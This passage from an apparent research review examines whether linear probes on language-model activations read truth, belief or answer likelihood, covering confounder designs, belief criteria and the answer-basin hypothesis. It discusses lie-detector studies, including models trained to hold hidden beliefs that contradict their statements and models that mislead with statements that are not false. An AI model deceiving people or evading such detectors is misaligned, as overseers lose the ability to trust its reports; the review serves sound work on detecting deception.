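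A better design would vary the rivals independently. Truth and three rivals, each with two values, give 16 combinations. With equal numbers of answers in each combination, a researcher can estimate b from the average difference in probe score between likely and unlikely answers, and estimate the other weights in the same way. If a probe is unaffected by likelihood, b should be close to zero, a much stricter requirement than b < a. The same data would show whether the probe fails when several rivals conflict with truth at once.

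Even this would cover only the rivals someone had thought of. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which introduced the follow-up probe, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The follow-up probe kept the most signal. The difference between trained and prompted lies is therefore another condition to test.

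*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can also reliably mislead with statements that are not false. A perfect truth probe would not flag these statements.

Some concepts that usually go with truth are hard to separate from it because researchers need statements whose truth value they know. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because they used simple, uncontroversial statements. Labelled examples of truths that hardly anyone believes are scarce, and they are useful only if the model also represents them as true.

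Von Klinski and colleagues' persona dataset contains a similar case of perfect aliasing. They discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the true answer is always the assistant's default answer. The dataset suits their goal of recovering the default belief, but the new probe's score of 0.976 can't show whether the probe reads truth or the default answer. To separate the two, a researcher would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. On those, a probe that follows the default answer would rank the true answers below the false ones.

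## From following truth to representing it

If a probe passed every confounder test and followed truth even on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, it would be good for checking facts but poor for identifying what the model believes. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, something in its activations should mark that claim as true, and a probe for belief should repeat the mistake. Probes for truth and belief should therefore give opposite results on the model's errors, so a result that supports one reading of a probe can count against the other.

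### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly true on questions the model should know | Confounder tests |
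| Coherence | The answers fit together across negation, "and" and rewording | Tests on negated, combined and reworded sentences |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | Frozen probes tested on new subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Ablation and steering |

Accuracy is not enough by itself, because on statements whose truth is settled, truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify.

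Coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1, as should p(A) and p(not A) for any statement A. This is a weak test, because the reversed score q = 1 − p also passes it. Combined statements provide a stronger test. If p is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.75 for "A and B", then q is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, which wrongly makes "A and B" more likely than A alone. But a probe for what most Westerners believe, or for what is true in some imaginary world, could also pass most tests of coherence.

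Uniformity mainly benefits the researcher. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject.

Dissociations between labels can test the first three conditions (accuracy, coherence and uniformity), but testing use requires an intervention. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probes met the accuracy condition, ranking rival trials perfectly by the true bit. But one of them failed when the model had to infer the bit, so the decoding was not uniform even within one game. They also did poorly on use, since steering along a mixed-fitted direction affected the model's answers less than steering along an ally-fitted one. The game concerns a single bit, so it doesn't test coherence.

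Use also requires a representation to affect the output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If someone pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation has influenced its advice in this way. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so the expected effect depends on the model's goal, which researchers may not know.

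### Five criteria for a truth probe

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies a partly different list to 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Criterion | What it requires | Closest condition for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The probe works on new statements from its training dataset | Accuracy |
| Generalization | It works on other subjects | Uniformity |
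| Selectivity | It does not label a statement true or false if the statement is neither | None |
| Manipulation | Moving activations along its direction changes the output predictably | Use |
| Locality | The change mainly affects relevant words | None |

Selectivity here differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. A test of coherence is missing, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plan to test logical combinations of statements.

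One test of selectivity used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false. A new probe, which adds a third class, "neither", and uses every token instead of only the last, did better on this test and transferred better to new subjects. However, invented names are unfamiliar, so the third class may partly reflect familiarity.

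Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the new probe's directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and infer that models do not place truth and falsehood on a single axis. But adding a third class, "neither", can produce this result. Suppose the average activations of the three classes form an equilateral triangle, and each class's direction runs from the midpoint of the other two averages to its own average. The "true" and "false" directions then have a cosine of −0.5, although the true and false averages still lie at the two ends of one line. The finding shows that the third class, which consists of statements about invented things, lies off that line. This is not surprising if the names of those things are unfamiliar.

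For manipulation and locality, they stopped each sentence just before its ending and moved the activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They measured the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of equal length. The effect specific to the correct ending is

[Δ(correct, forwards) − Δ(correct, backwards)] − [Δ(random, forwards) − Δ(random, backwards)]

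In standardized units, this was 0.439 for the new probe, 0.411 for the direction from *Truth is Universal* and 0.155 for a simple difference between average activations. The *Truth is Universal* direction did almost as well as the new probe, even though it failed the correlation and generalization criteria. A direction can therefore influence the output without being a reliable indicator of truth.

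The random ending is a weak control. After "The city of Riga is in", the word "Latvia" is both true and likely, while a random word is neither. A direction that only made likely words more likely would pass this test. A false but plausible ending, such as "Estonia", would be a better comparison.

### Behaviour or internal access

Even a state that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, contrast belief with acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as settled enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that her client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. But acceptance shifts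 with the practical stakes, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour in many contexts before they assign content to an internal state. They use an example from neuroscience, in which weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. Observations of fish catching prey then showed that such broad signals are mostly communication, while prey produce narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

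Herrmann and Levinstein give more weight to internal evidence because the usual ways of inferring beliefs from behaviour assume that the subject wants something. In one method, a person reports a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her degree of belief is p, the slope of her expected payment with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she earns most on average by reporting x = p. A language model can't collect the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and edit every one of its activations.

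Their claim that models offer little behaviour to study was stronger in 2024. Friedman and Duede point to models that run code, search and send e-mail, and so can be observed in many more contexts. But their objection does not require behaviour to be the only evidence. A researcher could give a model strong or weak evidence for a claim, with high or low stakes for being wrong, and apply the same probe to all four combinations without retraining it. The probe's score would look like belief if it changed only with the evidence, and like acceptance if it changed with the stakes. The researcher would still need behaviour to check that the model had registered the stakes.

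### When a probe beats the output

Researchers often say that a model knows more than it says when a probe gives better answers than the model's output. An early analysis, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguished three explanations:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They use this word without attributing an intention to the model.
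- Heterogeneity: the probe and the model do well on different questions.

In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old, most disagreements were of the first or third kind. Only one of three datasets had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The probe had therefore not captured all the information behind the model's answers.

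The probe also had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on similar examples, the model's answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets.

Later claims of hidden knowledge raise the same issue. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the model's text output does. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction from wrong answers to correct ones. Across five models, ranking answers along this direction identified the right one for 72% to 81% of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 29% to 40% for ranking by log-probability. They suggest that hidden states contain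 more information about correctness than the output uses. But directions from different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular in two of the three models compared, which counts against uniformity.

Hidden states have some built-in advantage over next-token probabilities, because a model computes those probabilities from the last layer's activation and they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. The useful measurement is how much a probe adds to a good predictor that does not use activations.

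Hidden states often add very little to predictions of correctness that already use the output or the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used information from the output. In detecting whether identifiers existed in a database, the AUROC rose by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.0289 and 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. Correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so a model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

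A gap between probe and output can remain when the output is a poor summary of what the model has worked out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own preference scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. But when models wrote out their answers to ordinary questions, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. A probe that beats the output may therefore have found a partial calculation, or it may only have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

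### Confidence signals that diverge in conversation

A probe that reads a model's confidence that its answer is true should broadly agree with other measures of that confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), an October study of short conversations, compared four such measures. The table shows how each measure's average over 200 trivia questions changed in Qwen2.5-7B after the user's second message.

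| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood of the answer | Frozen probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The last column comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. Tran trained the probe to predict whether first answers were correct and then froze it.

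Tran argues that the measures cannot all reflect a single underlying confidence. A reversed association would show this, meaning that two measures move in opposite directions in one comparison and in the same direction in another. Opposite signs alone would not. Asking again lowers stated confidence and raises likelihood from the first answer to the second, but replacing the repeated question with an objection and a wrong answer lowers both. So unless the differences are noise, more than one quantity varies. The second quantity could be trivial, because this model's stated confidence seems to fall simply as the conversation goes on.

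When the user asked again, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong, and by 0.32 when Tran tested the probe on questions outside its training data. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the model abandoned a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks an answer's persistence rather than its truth. On held-out questions, Llama-3-8B showed the same rise on persistent errors, but four other models did not show it reliably.

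If a probe's score rises while the model repeats a wrong answer, that counts against the claim that the probe tracks truth. It doesn't necessarily count against the claim that the probe tracks belief, since people can become surer of false beliefs. However, a request to answer again contains no new evidence, so a belief that responds to evidence should not grow stronger. Tran's results are correlational, so they do not show that whatever the probe detects causes the model to keep its answer.

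### The answer-basin hypothesis

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues propose a more general alternative, that probes for correctness, safety and social bias measure how likely the model is to give each answer rather than the concepts themselves.

An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital writes "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.2, and some version of "Sydney" with probability 0.4. The masses are then 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney. The concentration of the answers is the chance that two independent attempts agree:

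C = Σ m(a)² = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

where m(a) is the mass of answer a. According to the hypothesis, one direction tracks C before the model answers, and another ranks possible answers by mass once they have been written.

Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs. The correct answer always had the larger mass in the first set, and the wrong answer always did in the second. Correct answers were labeled positive in both. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first set were better at choosing held-out answers than the answers' average log-probability was, and probes trained on the second set were worse.

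"Correct" and "smaller mass" are again perfectly aliased in the second set, because they are the same label there, and the probes generalized as if they had learned "smaller mass". Li and Kim's experiment on grammar had a similar design but a different outcome. Their probes still recognized grammatical sentences after training on data where the grammatical sentences were the improbable ones. A correctness probe therefore seems to depend more on the model's preferences than a grammar probe does, although the methods differed in other ways.

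Another experiment trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, which they learned to rank by mass. On a set of school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B then chose the correct answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for average log-probability. A probe can thus seem to detect correctness without being trained on any correct answers, because the answer with the largest mass is usually correct. This makes high accuracy weak evidence for a truth direction, but it does not rule one out.

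Yu and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-4B along a direction from wrong answers to correct ones. The edit favoured whichever of the two answers started with more probability, even when that answer was wrong. One would expect this from a direction that strengthens existing preferences, and such a direction could also pass Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test with random endings.

### Separating truth, belief and answer mass

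When a model answers a plain question honestly, its most probable answer is also the best guide to what it believes. Results from such questions can therefore count against a truth probe without counting against a belief probe. To separate truth, belief and the most probable answer, a researcher needs questions that the model consistently gets wrong and prompts that make it give answers it does not believe. The table covers two-option questions in which A is always the true option and the options appear in shuffled order.

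| Question and prompt | True answer | Default answer | Answer with more mass now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, plain question | A | A | A |
| Known fact, instruction to lie | A | A | B |
| Consistent error, plain question | A | B | B |
| Consistent error, instruction to lie | A | B | A |

In the last row the model tries to lie and tells the truth by accident. The default answer stands in for belief.

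Let D be 1 if the default answer is A and −1 if it is B, and define M in the same way for the answer with more mass now. If a probe adds up the three influences, its score for A exceeds its score for B by

gap = 2(t + d·D + m·M)

where t, d and m are the weights of truth, default answer and current mass. Suppose the gaps in the four rows are 2.4, 1.2, −2.0 and −0.8. Half their average gives t = 0.1. Reversing the signs of the last two gaps and again taking half the average gives d = 0.8, and reversing those of the middle two gives m = 0.3. This probe would mostly read the default answer.

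Published results cover part of this design. In the second row, Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probes and the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues favoured true answers although the models strongly preferred false ones, which current mass alone cannot explain. But the answer-basin hypothesis could still hold if these probes read the mass an answer would have had without the instruction. The two rows with consistent errors would show whether a probe reads truth or only the default answer. A related test would use pairs of answers with equal mass, where a probe that reads only mass should do no better than chance.

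Even if the default answer had a large weight, the probe might read either a belief that the model uses for many purposes or only a tendency to give a certain answer. Jayabahu's game could help distinguish these because it specifies a goal for each listener. Suppose the secret bit is 0, so the model tells an ally 0 and a rival 1, and a researcher steers the model along the probe's direction towards 1.

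| What the direction carries | Effect on the answer to an ally | Effect on the answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the bit | Moves from 0 towards 1 | Moves from 1 towards 0 |
| A preference for answering 1 | Moves from 0 towards 1 | Stays at 1 |
| The strength of the model's current preference | Stays at 0 | Stays at 1 |

Jayabahu counted answers only from rival trials where the bit was 1, so his steering results cannot show which row is right. A result like the first row would be good evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because the same edit would have changed two answers in opposite directions, each as the model's goal requires.
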